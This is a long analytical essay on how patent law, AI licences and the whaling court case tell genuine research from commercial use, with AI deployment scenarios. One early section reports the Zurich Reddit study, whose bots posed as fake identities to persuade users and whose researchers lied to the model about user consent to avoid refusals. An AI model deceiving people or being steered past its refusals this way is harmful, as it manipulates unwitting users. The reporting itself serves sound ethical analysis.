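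Microsoft deserves some credit for acting quickly, but by then it had lost most of its control over the model, much as Meta had when somebody leaked the weights of LLaMA in 2023. Of the five tests, only a hazard test could have made much difference, and only before release. Microsoft had the information to apply one, because it had warned about impersonation and fraud in its own notes. It could have offered the model as a hosted service, or released it without the ability to copy a voice from a recording.

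### Genuine research that did harm

Many experiments on AI and persuasion use paid volunteers who know they are in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test AI in ordinary arguments. From November 2024 to March 2025, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), they ran bots on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They had registered their plan in advance and had no product to sell, so the work was academic research under almost any licence's definition.

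The bots wrote 1,783 comments. The most successful version, which tailored its arguments to the person it was answering, changed minds 18% of the time, according to The Decoder. iAfrica reports that in the draft findings, the bots were three to six times as persuasive as human commenters, measured by how often users marked their view as changed.

Some of that success may have come from lying. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also lied to the model, telling it that the Reddit users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, presumably so that it wouldn't refuse.

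An ethics committee had reviewed the Reddit experiment as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation, according to the university's explanation, quoted by Ho (2025) in the Washington Post. The university said the committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes. The committee's decisions were not legally binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

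The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told their users about the deception and complained to the university. Reddit banned the accounts and prepared legal demands against the researchers. The committee issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

The researchers defended their bot experiment on Reddit users as a way to learn about the threat from persuasive AI and said the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Telling users about the bots would have created a real methodological problem, since people who know they are arguing with a machine may argue differently. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that study participants provide a service, so researchers have to tell them about the risks, even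 low ones.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the moderators pointing out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. The comparison is a bit unfair to the Zurich team, because a test on old posts can't measure whether their writers would have changed their minds. But the team could have recruited volunteers from the forum and told them that some replies over the next few months would come from AI, without saying which.

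The Zurich team would easily have passed a status test and a purpose test. An outcome test would also have missed the problem, because the deception was over before there were any results to sell or publish. An activity test suits this case because the bots were arguing with people who didn't know about the study, which is deployment as well as research. A hazard test might have worked, but only if it covered deception and not just weapons and malware.

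### Product testing that avoided the research label

In the cases so far, calling the work research brought some advantage, but research can also bring duties that give an organisation a reason to call its work something else. In a one-week experiment on 689,003 users in January 2012, Facebook showed some people fewer cheerful posts from their friends in their news feeds and others fewer gloomy ones. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts went on to use slightly fewer positive words themselves, by about 0.1%, and slightly more negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had both worked at Cornell University.

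The paper caused an uproar, mostly because nobody had asked the users for consent. An experiment on how emotions spread, published in a scientific journal, surely meets the US definition of research. But the federal rules on consent apply mainly to work that the government funds or that institutions have agreed to put under them, and neither was true of Facebook's experiment. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its review programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes and Hancock had seen only the results. The journal's editors then published an expression of concern, noting that the company had no obligation to follow the federal rules, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent.

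Kramer and his co-authors argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Forbes reported that the company added research to the policy's listed uses in May 2012, four months after the experiment. Facebook responded to the criticism by setting up an internal review process later in 2014, though it chose the reviewers and wrote the standards itself.

The Facebook experiment had a tiny effect on any one person, and companies run thousands of similar tests to decide what to show people. Ordinary product testing may well not need a full ethics review. But the case shows the difficulty of defining research by what an organisation calls it. A start-up could call its free pilot a study to satisfy a model's licence, then call the same pilot product improvement when somebody asks about consent.

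Facebook avoided outside review because it was a private company and did the work for internal purposes. Under an activity test, a regulator could treat Facebook and the Zurich team alike, since both secretly changed what people saw online to measure the effect on them.

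## Why did patent law's research exception shrink in the United States and survive in Europe?

Judges in patent cases have been trying to distinguish research from business since 1813. American judges have narrowed their research exception almost to nothing. European countries wrote theirs into statute in different words, and both companies and universities can use it.

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited number of years. In return, the inventor publishes a description that others can learn from. In the United States, any one of those three acts infringes, and the patent owner needn't prove a lost sale. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, explained this in *Roche Products, Inc. v. Bolar Pharmaceutical Co., Inc.* (1984).

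Taken literally, that rule defeats part of the bargain. An engineer who builds a patented pump to find out whether it works as described has made and used it, even if she then takes it apart. Without an exception, anyone would need the inventor's permission to test the pump or to learn from it how to design a better one.

### From scientific experiments to idle curiosity

The American exception began with Joseph Story, a Supreme Court justice hearing cases in Massachusetts. Amos Whittemore had a patent on a machine for making cards, the wire-toothed tools used to comb cotton and wool, and sued William Cutter for copying it. Story wrote that Congress could not have meant to punish someone who built a machine "merely for philosophical experiments", or to find out whether it produced the effects described. "Philosophical" then meant roughly "scientific".

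The exception did not help Cutter. According to the court's report of *Whittemore et al. v. Cutter* (1813), the jury at the retrial found that he had made the machine and set damages at $350, although Story had told the jurors that making it without using it warranted only nominal damages.

Story repeated the idea that October in *Sawin et al. v. Guild*. A deputy sheriff had seized three patented nail-cutting machines from the patent's owners, who owed $567.27, and sold the materials. The owners sued him for infringing their patent. Story rejected the claim and explained along the way that making a machine infringes only if the maker intends to use it for profit, and not just to experiment or to check that the published description is accurate.

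Story had therefore excused two things, scientific experiments in general and tests of whether the invention works. Later judges largely forgot the tests. By 1861 a New York court thought it settled that the exception covered experiments done purely out of scientific interest, curiosity or "mere amusement". In a leading treatise of 1890, Professor Robinson tied the exception to the patent owner's income. He argued that an experiment done to satisfy curiosity did not reduce that income, but one that adapted the invention to the experimenter's own business did.

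The Court of Claims, whose decisions bind the Federal Circuit, supplied the phrase that later narrowed the US research exception the most. In Pitcairn v. United States (1976), the government had tested helicopters that used patented rotor designs. The government sold nothing, but the court held that tests "in keeping with the legitimate business" of the user still infringe.

The Federal Circuit applied that phrase to Bolar, a generic drug maker, in 1984. Bolar wanted to sell a copy of Roche's sleeping pill Dalmane as soon as the patent expired. Approval could take more than two years, so Bolar obtained five kilograms of the active ingredient in 1983 and prepared to run the tests the regulator required. The trial court called this use trivial and experimental. The Federal Circuit disagreed because Bolar was acting "solely for business reasons". Congress later allowed tests for drug approval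 but left the general exception unchanged.

The Federal Circuit's *Embrex v. Service Engineering Corp* (2000) is a more awkward case, because the defendant was looking for a way around a patent, which is useful when it leads to a new invention. Embrex had the rights to a method of vaccinating chickens before they hatch by injecting a particular region of the egg. Service Engineering hired two scientists, one of them a professor at the University of Delaware, to test whether injecting a different region would also work. The chicks gained little immunity, and most of the needles went through into the patented region. Service Engineering was also seeking orders for its machine at the time, and it lost. The court limited the exception to acts "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". One judge, writing separately, would have ruled out anything with the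 "slightest commercial implication".

### The lasers at Duke

In the mid-1980s John Madey ran a well-regarded programme at Stanford University on free-electron lasers, which make light from a beam of fast-moving electrons. He personally owned two patents that covered some of the equipment. Duke University hired him in 1988, and he moved the laboratory there the next year.

Madey directed the laboratory for almost a decade before he and the university fell out. Duke said he managed it badly, while Madey said Duke wanted to use the equipment for research that its government funding didn't cover. Duke removed him as director in 1997 and kept operating some of the equipment after he resigned in 1998. Madey sued for patent infringement.

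The trial judge sided with Duke. He excused uses that were "solely for research, academic or experimental purposes", and he required Madey to prove that Duke's use was something else. To establish Duke's purposes, he relied on the university's patent policy, in which Duke described itself as dedicated to teaching, research and the expansion of knowledge, and denied that it did research mainly to develop patents and commercial applications. Madey pointed out that the laboratory had set an hourly fee for industrial users, though it had not yet charged anyone, and that its website expressed interest in corporate partnerships, but the judge dismissed this evidence. In effect, his test depended on what kind of institution Duke was and how it described its own work.

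In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit rejected nearly all of this. The judges held that Duke had to prove that the exception applied, and that the trial judge had defined it too broadly and given too much weight to Duke's non-profit status. They accepted that major universities often fund projects with no commercial application, but said those projects "unmistakably further the institution's legitimate business objectives", which include educating students and staff, raising the university's standing, and attracting grants. An act that furthers an institution's legitimate business doesn't qualify for the exception, they held, even if nobody hopes to earn money from it. In a footnote they added that Duke ran an aggressive patent licensing programme of its own.

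Duke did win on one of the three machines, which stood in its laboratory but belonged to another university, whose professor held the key. The judges sent the rest of the case back to the trial court, where Duke could still argue that the government's rights in the patents protected it. Duke asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, complaining that the ruling "seals the coffin on the experimental use exception for private universities" (Miller, 2003, *Sealing the Coffin on the Experimental Use Exception*). The Court declined.

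### Who could still use the American exception

Suppose a chemist uses a patented instrument without permission. The US exception doesn't cover her if she works for a university, a drug company or a charity set up to study cancer, because her research furthers her employer's business. It might still protect the people least likely to discover much, such as a retired engineer who builds a patented laser in his garage out of curiosity and has no plans to sell anything.

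Cai concludes that the court in *Madey v. Duke University* "practically eliminated" the defence for academic research. Saunders (2003) argues that the court was wrong to treat university research as driven by competition for prestige, students and grants.

The court had a point, though, because universities are among the main customers for scientific instruments, and very few people buy a free-electron laser for anything but research. If every university could copy one for research, a patent on it would be worth very little. The trial judge's version of the exception would have let Duke run Madey's lasers for free until the patents expired, by relying on a statement in its own policy.

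But the "legitimate business" test doesn't separate the uses that hurt an inventor from those that don't. Under this test, a student who switches on the electron gun once, to see whether it performs as the patent describes, furthers Duke's business as much as a laboratory that runs the gun every day. The appeal judges could decide the issue without describing any of Duke's experiments. Their rule is easy to check and hard to evade by relabelling a project, because almost no label would qualify it for the exception. But the rule is unconnected to the exception's original purpose, which was to let people test inventions and learn from them.

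### Experimenting on an invention, or with it

Some critics predicted that the Duke ruling would push research towards countries with less strict patent laws, according to Weschler in the New York University Law Review. One candidate was the United Kingdom, where section 60(5)(b) of the Patents Act 1977 excuses an act "done for experimental purposes relating to the subject-matter of the invention". Most European countries have a similar provision because they harmonised their patent laws, according to IPcopy's *Does every experiment need a test tube* (2012).

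The words "relating to the subject-matter" limit the exception to experimenting *on* an invention, as opposed to experimenting *with* it. A physicist who measures whether a patented microscope is as sharp as the patent claims, or changes the lens to see if she can improve it, is experimenting on the microscope, so the exception covers her. A biologist who uses the microscope to count bacteria is experimenting on bacteria, and has to buy the microscope like anyone else.

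Under this approach, a court would have had to ask how Duke was using the lasers. Measuring how the electron gun behaved at higher power would probably qualify for the exception, but using the laser to study a protein would not. The inventor keeps the market for laboratory lasers, and other physicists may still find out how his laser works.

A commercial motive need not defeat this exception. The paragraph just before it, section 60(5)(a), excuses acts done "privately and for purposes which are not commercial". Parliament left the condition about commerce out of this exception, so a company can rely on it even if it hopes to profit from what it learns. That makes sense because a competitor is often best placed to find a fault in an invention or improve it. What the competitor learns may eventually reduce the owner's sales, but a patent protects the owner against copying of the invention,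 not against better rivals. The competitor still can't sell the patented product while the patent lasts.

The act must still be an experiment. In a British case about a product called CDB 63, a company had sent samples to the agriculture ministry to get official approval. The Court of Appeal followed an earlier decision, Monsanto v Stauffer, and held that the company had not done this to discover something unknown or test a hypothesis (CMS's *Adventitious infringement; purposive construction; unclear claims; and experimental use* summarises the judgment). Bolar had also lost over tests for a regulator, but the American judges objected that those tests served its business.

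Many clinical trials both answer an open question about a drug and produce the data that a regulator wants. Newton Media's *Experimental use exemptions in the UK*, a trade guide, says that the exemption matters particularly in the life sciences, and by 2012 the UK's Intellectual Property Office was consulting on infringement in clinical and field trials. The British wording leaves room for dispute over which trials qualify, but at least the dispute is about the trial itself.

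Much of the divergence is probably due to who wrote the rule. American judges had no statutory text to work from, only Story's remark and the decisions that followed it, and they tended to quote the narrowest phrases. In 1984 the Federal Circuit refused to create a new exception for drug testing because it considered that a job for Congress. European judges had to apply a statutory sentence under which they considered the object of the experiment. American universities also patented much more of their publicly funded research after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which made it easier for a court to see them as businesses.

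### What scientists did after the Duke ruling

The ruling made much ordinary American science unlawful, at least on paper, but most scientists carried on as before. In a survey published in 2005, John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen found that only 5% of 414 biomedical researchers in universities, government and non-profit institutions regularly checked for patents that might affect their research, and 2% had started checking in the two years since the ruling. More institutions were telling staff to respect patents, but this made little difference, as 5.9% of those who had received such instructions checked, compared with 4.5% of the rest.

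Only 32 of 381 respondents, or 8%, believed they had recently used knowledge covered by someone else's patent. Four of them had changed their approach and five had delayed an experiment by more than a month. Nobody had abandoned a line of research. The true number of infringers was surely higher, since people who never look for patents rarely know when they infringe one. But they would have noticed if a patent owner had stopped their work. Even among 93 other scientists who worked on three heavily patented proteins, only 3% had stopped a project in the previous two years because of a patent.

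*Patents versus patenting* (Lei, Juneja and Wright, 2009) found that agricultural biologists behaved in much the same way. Of 85 respondents at four American campuses, 77 had never checked in five years whether a tool they might need was patented. More than 80% rejected the idea that an academic exemption let them ignore infringement. They didn't check because they didn't expect anyone to sue. One said that if he did his research and made no money, "even if I broke the law, nothing would happen to me".

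He was probably right. A company gains little by suing a professor who has no profits to hand over and may be a future customer or collaborator. Walsh and his colleagues noted that clinical diagnostic testing, where the research is itself a commercial activity, was different. Patent owners there were more likely to assert their rights, and researchers were more likely to give up. So in practice American academics had a research exception, but it depended on patent owners choosing not to sue.

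Physical materials caused much more trouble than patents. In the 2005 survey, 19% of researchers said the last person they had asked for a material, such as a cell line, had refused. About one in 14 abandoned a project each year because other academics wouldn't share. Lei and colleagues found that 42% of their respondents had been delayed in getting tools they needed, by almost nine months on average. The respondents mostly blamed the formal agreements that universities require before a material changes hands. They connected the agreements with patenting, and on balance thought intellectual property was bad for research in their field. *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* (Cohen and Walsh, 2008) points to an older worry, that scientists competing for recognition hold things back from each other.

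Both surveys are small and old, and rely on scientists' own accounts of their behaviour. Still, the pattern fits AI quite well. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse access, like a laboratory with the only sample of a cell line. A company that has released its weights is closer to a patent owner, who has a legal right but little idea who is infringing it. If academics who use AI models behave like the biologists, many will not read a research-use clause closely, and the developer will seldom object until somebody starts making money.

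### Studying a model, or using it to study something else

AI licences are agreements with their own wording, so patent law doesn't decide what they mean. But a developer could borrow the European distinction between experimenting on an invention and experimenting with it. Researchers who measure how often a model makes mistakes, or try to work out why, are experimenting on the model, while those who use AlphaFold 3 to predict the shape of a malaria protein are experimenting with it.

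One way to tell research on a model from research that merely uses it is to ask whether a different model would have served. A historian who has Llama transcribe parish registers could switch to Qwen and still be writing the same history. Someone measuring how often Llama invents names in parish registers couldn't switch, because Llama is the subject. An outsider can usually answer the question from a research plan or a published paper, without guessing at motives.

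The distinction between studying a model and using it as a tool gives sensible answers in several cases that the licences handle badly. An engineer who spends a week testing whether a model is good enough for her employer to buy is studying it, and it shouldn't matter that she works for a company. Mistral's research licence excludes her. If her colleagues then use the same copy to make pictures for adverts, they are using it as a tool, whatever they call the machine it runs on. A drug company's grant doesn't change what a doctoral student is studying, so the licence would not have to define indirect commercial benefit. A hospital that sorts its referrals with a model every morning is using it as a tool, even if it also records the results for a paper. If staff sort the referrals themselves and later run the model on the same cases to count its errors, they are studying it.

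In other cases, a clause that allowed only the study of models would exclude too much research. It would shut out nearly all the scientists who want AlphaFold 3, because they want to use it to study proteins. Google DeepMind offers the model to universities for that purpose. A similar result is acceptable in patent law because biologists can buy the microscopes they need, but some developers give academics a model so that they can use it as an instrument. Those developers need a second permission with a different condition, much as the UK statute has a separate paragraph for private, non-commercial acts.

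Language models also blur the distinction between studying a tool and using it for research, in a way that microscopes don't. Suppose a political scientist asks a model to answer an opinion poll as if it were 1,000 different voters. The model is her instrument if she reports what voters think, but her subject if she reports how closely its answers match those of real voters. She could run the same program in both cases and choose between them when she writes up the results. The second version is useful research, but a licence that relied on this difference alone would be easy to get round.

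The start-up that gives 200 customers a free service causes a similar problem. It can say that it is studying the model, and this may be true, because a chatbot's behaviour, unlike a pump's, depends on what people type into it. The British requirement to be testing a hypothesis or discovering something unknown would help a little, because the start-up would have to name something it didn't know and explain why it needed 200 customers to find out. But plenty of product launches could meet that requirement, because companies don't know how their products will do.

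The distinction offers even less protection to people outside the study. It comes from a branch of law that protects the owner's market, and Robinson's 1890 version was openly about the owner's income. The Zurich researchers who sent bots to argue with Reddit users were studying how persuasive language models are, so they were experimenting on the models as well as on the users. A man who tries to get instructions for a nerve agent out of a model is plainly studying the model. Both would qualify for an exception based on this distinction, while a linguist who uses the same model to sort harmless old letters by dialect would not. A developer whose research-use clause is meant to prevent harm would draw the line in the wrong place by adopting it.

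Publication adds a further difficulty for AI models. Someone who reads a paper about a patented pump must still build the pump to use it, and building it for business infringes the patent. But a scientist who studies a model's safeguards by training them away can publish the resulting weights, which gives every reader a working copy of the altered model.

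## How do courts tell an experiment from early commercial use?

Patent courts have also had to judge experiments by people who openly meant to sell the result. In the United States, an inventor who sells an invention or puts it into public use more than a year before applying for a patent generally loses the right to one. This rule stops inventors from selling a machine for ten years, applying only when a rival appears, and then keeping the rival out for the whole life of the patent. But inventors sometimes have to test an invention in public to find out whether it works, so courts excuse early use, and even early sales, if the inventor was experimenting. Inventors who apply late therefore have a reason to describe their earlier use or sales as experiments.

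### Seventy-five feet of wooden road

Samuel Nicholson invented a road surface of wooden blocks on a waterproof base, with gravel and tar packed between the rows. In 1848 he laid about 75 feet of it at his own expense on a toll road near Boston, and traffic ran over it for six years before he applied for a patent. At the time, the law allowed two years of public use before an application. When the patent's owner later sued the city of Elizabeth, New Jersey, and its paving contractors for copying the surface, they argued that those six years made the patent void.

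In *City of Elizabeth v. American Nicholson Pavement Co.* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Nicholson was experimenting when he laid his wooden pavement on a public road. He could not test it properly anywhere else, and he had to wait to find out whether the wood would rot. He had put the blocks in front of the toll house, where wagons carrying five or six tons stopped and started. The toll collector testified that Nicholson came almost every day, struck the pavement with his cane and asked how people liked it. He never sold the pavement or let anyone else lay it. If he had let Boston pave other streets with it, the Court said, the invention would have been in public use.

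The road company collected tolls throughout, and Nicholson was its treasurer and a stockholder. The Court didn't count this against him. It compared the drivers to people who have their grain ground at a mill where an inventor is trying out a new machine. The drivers were paying to use the road, and would presumably have paid the same toll to drive on stone. The Court did warn that Nicholson would have lost the patent if he had used the invention for profit, "and not by way of experiment", for more than two years before applying.

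### What later courts look for

In *Allen Engineering Corporation v. Bartell Industries, Inc.* (2002), the Federal Circuit listed 13 factors to help separate an experiment from a commercial sale. Six concern how the test was run: who conducted it, how long it lasted, how much control the inventor kept, whether anyone kept records, whether the testing was systematic, and whether the inventor monitored the invention throughout. Three concern the need for the test: the nature of the invention, whether testing in public was necessary, and whether the invention needed a trial under real conditions. The other four concern dealings with users: payment, any promise of secrecy, the degree of commercial exploitation during the test, and the inventor's contacts with potential customers. The factors carry no fixed weights, and some won't apply in a given case.

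Allen Engineering had sold more than 100 of its Red Rider, a ride-on machine for smoothing wet concrete. The trial judge excused the early sales because the Red Rider was a prototype that the company kept modifying. The appeal judges said he should have asked whether the company's main purpose in selling the machines was to experiment, because a product can be unfinished and still be on ordinary sale. They pointed him to testimony from the company's president, who had said "we wanted to get [the Red Rider] in the marketplace" and admitted not telling buyers that it was a test machine. Under this rule, the word "beta" on a software product would prove very little, since companies can leave it there for years.

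The Federal Circuit's *Electromotive Division of General Motors Corporation v. Transportation Systems Division* (2005) concerned bearings for locomotive engines. General Motors' locomotive division tested new bearings indoors, then installed them in locomotives that railways had already ordered. It called this stage a field programme, and company policy required it before full production, so the engineers may well have believed they were testing. But Union Pacific, which received two of the locomotives, had no protocol to follow and no duty to report anything. General Motors examined a bearing only when a turbocharger failed and was returned under the ordinary warranty. The only evidence that the railway knew of a test was vague testimony and a memo from one of the inventors.

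The judges held that an inventor's private intention to experiment can't turn a sale into an experiment. They added customers' awareness of the test to the list of factors, and concluded that control and awareness "ordinarily must be proven". General Motors lost its patent on those bearings. It lost a second patent because it had sold another railway spare bearings of a different type, and there was no sign that anyone meant to test them.

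Whether the inventor charged for the invention does not settle the question. In an earlier case, the inventors of a floating plastic dock sold one to the owner of a fishing camp on a rough stretch of the Mississippi for 75% of the eventual retail price. They inspected it regularly over a summer and kept their patent. An inventor named Lough gave six prototypes of a boat seal to friends, never asked how they were working, and lost his case. Lisle Corporation gave prototypes of a tool to repair shops without payment or a confidentiality agreement, applied for its patent more than 30 months later, and won its case, according to Mondaq's *Convincing Evidence of Experimental Use Rebuts Public Use*.

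A test also has to produce results that somebody looks at. *Experimental Use* (2024), an article for patent practitioners, describes how Clock Spring defended its early use of a pipe-repair method as a test of durability. The court rejected this argument because the company had buried the repaired pipes and didn't dig any up until after it had applied for the patent. Trials of whether a product suits one particular customer don't count as experiments either, especially if the customer runs them.

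The test is formally about purpose, but the inventor has to prove that purpose with facts an outsider can check. This makes it much harder to evade than a licence that says "for research purposes only". However, the test has 13 unweighted factors, so a company deciding whether to start a trial will find it difficult to predict how a court would rule. Treating the inventor's control and the customer's awareness of the experiment as near-requirements makes this a good deal easier.

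### A safe harbour for work headed to a regulator

After Bolar lost its case over the sleeping pill, Congress created an exemption for tests of that kind. Section 271(e)(1) of the patent statute allows a company to make, use, sell or import someone else's patented invention, but "solely for uses reasonably related" to producing information and submitting it under a federal law that regulates drugs. The Supreme Court extended the exemption to medical devices in 1990. A company with a commercial motive can rely on the exemption, because it is meant to let rivals prepare for sale before the patent runs out.

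In *Merus N.V. v. Xencor, Inc* (2025), the federal trial court in Delaware divides the rule into an ends test and a means test. Under the ends test, the law must require approval before the company may sell its product. Under the means test, the company's use of the invention must be reasonably related to getting that approval.

In Merck v. Integra (2005), the Supreme Court broadly interpreted the patent exemption for research related to drug approval. The exemption can cover experiments that fail and results that are never submitted to the regulator. The drug maker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a compound may work through a particular biological process to produce a particular effect, and the research must be of a kind that would belong in a submission if it succeeded. Basic research by someone with no particular drug in mind and no reason to expect the effect is "surely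 not" covered. An American scientist who only wants to understand a patented compound therefore gets no protection from this exemption and, since the Duke ruling, almost none from the older exemption for experimental use. The newer exemption favours companies developing products because Congress mainly wanted to protect competition.

Judges then disagreed about when the exemption ends. In Classen v. Biogen (2011), the Federal Circuit held that it does not cover information that companies routinely report long after approval. The next year, in Momenta v. Amphastar, a different panel held that the exemption didn't depend on whether a drug already had approval. When the same dispute returned in 2015, the court departed from the 2012 ruling, saying that keeping to it would cause "manifest injustice". It held that the exemption does not cover routine testing and record-keeping during commercial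 production, even if the regulator requires the records.

### The heart valves that stayed in the bag

Meril, an Indian company, makes artificial heart valves that compete with those of the American firm Edwards Lifesciences. In September 2019 a Meril employee flew to a medical conference in San Francisco with two sample valve systems in a bag. The bag stayed in his hotel closet and then in a storage room, and another employee later took it to Europe. Nobody at the conference saw the valves, but Edwards sued over the import.

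In *Edwards Lifesciences Corporation v. Meril Life Sciences Pvt. Ltd* (2024), two of the three Federal Circuit judges sided with Meril. They said the test was whether the import was for a use reasonably related to a submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), regardless of Meril's reasons for importing the valves or what it had done with them. Before the conference, Meril had drafted an outline of a clinical trial, contacted the FDA, and hired a consultant to help with its application. Doctors who might run the trial attended the conference, and Meril made its submission that December. Edwards pointed to instructions that let Meril's staff make sales offers for other countries at the conference, but nobody had made one.

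Judge Lourie dissented because he read "solely" to mean "alone". On that reading, a company that imports a device partly to promote it loses the exemption, and he thought a jury should have decided whether Meril had done that. The majority read "solely" as modifying "for uses", so each act must be for a use reasonably related to a submission, but the company may have other purposes as well. They relied on AbTox v. Exitron (1997), where the court protected tests even though the patent owner said their real aim was to attract customers and a buyer.

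Lourie's reading is better as ordinary English, because the majority's seems to give "solely" no effect. But his reading would make courts examine motives again, in a business where every company hopes to sell its product. He could answer that Congress expected companies to prepare for later sales, and that only promotion going on at the time should count against them. Even then, the court would have needed a trial about what Meril intended to do with two valves that nobody saw.

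Later decisions have left the majority's reading in place. The full Federal Circuit declined to reconsider it in August 2024 (Berg 2024, *Fed. Circ. Won't Rethink IP Safe Harbor Case*), and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025 (Kass 2025, *Supreme Court Turns Away IP Safe Harbor Dispute*). The law firm Haug Partners, in *The Sole Meaning of “Solely”* (2025), took the refusal as a sign that the Supreme Court supports the broad reading, but a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling on its merits. In September 2025 the District of Delaware dismissed Merus's suit accusing Xencor of using patented methods to find antibodies long before Xencor chose any as a candidate for approval.

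The same argument could arise over Mistral's research licence and the AI Act, which have similar wording. The hospital that sorts referrals with a model while studying the model's errors would not qualify under Lourie's reading, but the study might be enough under the majority's.

### A two-month trial, and the same trial a year later

The start-up that gives 200 customers free access to its service is a good test of both doctrines. Suppose the service is an AI assistant that helps shopkeepers fill in tax forms, and access ends on a fixed date after two months. The start-up follows a written protocol for measuring how often the assistant makes a mistake that the shopkeeper doesn't notice. Every shopkeeper signs a page explaining that this is a test. Each week, staff read the conversations and compare the assistant's answers with a tax adviser's.

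A court applying the 13 factors would probably call this an experiment. The start-up controls it and keeps records, the users know about it, and nobody pays. Answering the question also requires real users, since staff pretending to be shopkeepers would know too much about where the assistant goes wrong.

The start-up can also justify having 200 users in its trial. If a serious fault affects one shopkeeper in 100 at random, a trial with 20 people has about an 18% chance of revealing it, and a trial with 200 has about an 87% chance. With 2,000 the chance is nearly 100%, but a company that wants that many users should be able to name the rarer fault it is looking for.

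A year later the same shopkeepers each pay $30 a month, for a total of $6,000. The protocol has lapsed, and staff look at a conversation only when someone complains. This is very close to General Motors' field programme. A court would almost certainly call it commercial use, even if the founders are still learning from their customers, as every business does, and the website still says "beta".

Several things have changed at once, so it helps to change them one at a time.

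| One change to the two-month trial | Still an experiment? | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers pay a reduced price | Probably | The floating dock |
| It runs for a year to cover every tax deadline, under the same protocol | Probably | Nicholson's road |
| It runs for a year although the start-up already has its answer | Probably not | General Motors had already tested its bearings indoors |
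| Nobody tells the shopkeepers it is a test | Almost certainly not | Union Pacific |
| Staff store the conversations but never read them | Almost certainly not | The buried pipes |
| The start-up lets other firms offer the assistant to their own customers | Almost certainly not | Boston paving other streets |

Charging a fee or running a longer trial would not decide the question by itself, though charging full price would make it much harder to argue that the main purpose was to experiment. Dropping the protocol matters more, because the start-up would then have little evidence that it was controlling a test or learning anything specific. Whether the shopkeepers know they are part of a test is the easiest fact to change and probably the most important.

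None of the 13 factors concerns harm. Nicholson designed his blocks partly to stop horses slipping, but the Supreme Court didn't consider how many had slipped. A shopkeeper who relies on a wrong answer may face the same tax penalty during a careful trial as during a paid service. The two-month trial is both an experiment and a deployment. A licence that protects the developer's market could therefore sensibly allow it, but one concerned with safety would need further conditions, such as having the adviser check each form before the shopkeeper files it.

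The drug-approval exemption would not cover either version, because tax software needs no approval under the law that regulates drugs and devices. The exemption is fairly easy to apply only because the results go to a regulator outside the company, and most AI products have no equivalent of the FDA.

Suppose instead that the start-up's product tells clinics which moles in photographs may be cancer. It needs FDA approval, and a rival owns a patent on the method. A two-month trial on 200 patients, designed to produce data for the application, fits the exemption well. The start-up could show the same results to investors without losing protection. Charging the clinics is riskier. The statute lists selling among the protected acts, but according to the congressional report on the law, the exemption didn't permit commercial sale of the patented drug.

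After a year of charging fees without a protocol, the start-up would be collecting little data it could submit, so it would probably lose the exemption. If the product had been approved by then, the exemption wouldn't cover ordinary use in clinics, however good the records were. Courts can also divide a project. In Amgen v. Hospira (2019), the jury considered why the company had made each of 21 batches of a drug and found that the exemption protected only seven. If the application needed 200 patients and the start-up had signed up 500, a jury could treat the other 300 separately.

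## How have courts and regulators exposed research in name only?

An inventor who claims a sale was an experiment has to show a court how he ran the trial, and governments sometimes have to do the same. Japan hunted whales in the Antarctic for more than 25 years under a treaty's exception for scientific research, and in 2014 an international court decided whether one of its programmes qualified.

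### A permit to kill whales

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which decides how many whales its members may catch. Article VIII lets a member government exempt its own nationals from these limits by giving them a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions the government "thinks fit". Permit holders must process the carcasses as far as practicable, so they may sell the meat.

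In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to cut commercial catches to zero. Japan objected, and in 1983 a Japanese official described the government's goal as "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan withdrew its objection in 1986. The season after the ban took effect for Japan, it began a research programme called JARPA, which killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years.

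A second programme, JARPA II, followed in November 2005. Each year Japan issued permits to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation it subsidised, to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The stated aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem, model how whale species compete for food, track changes in whale stocks and improve the management of minke whales. Australia sued in 2010, and New Zealand intervened. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four.

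### What the judges declined to decide

Japan argued that the government issuing a permit was best placed to evaluate the research. The judges accepted that a government may refuse a permit or attach conditions, but held that whether the killing of whales is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception".

Australia wanted the Court to define scientific research. Its expert, Marc Mangel, proposed that research must have defined and achievable objectives, kill animals only when no other method would work, go through peer review, and avoid harming the stock. The judges thought these criteria described good research, but not necessarily what the treaty meant by "scientific research", and they offered no definition of their own. They accepted that Japan's work broadly counted as scientific research because its scientists were systematically collecting and analysing data.

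Japan lost because its programme did not satisfy the words "for purposes of", which the judges treated as a separate requirement that a programme could fail even if it included real science. They asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives. They did not ask whether the objectives were important, or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them.

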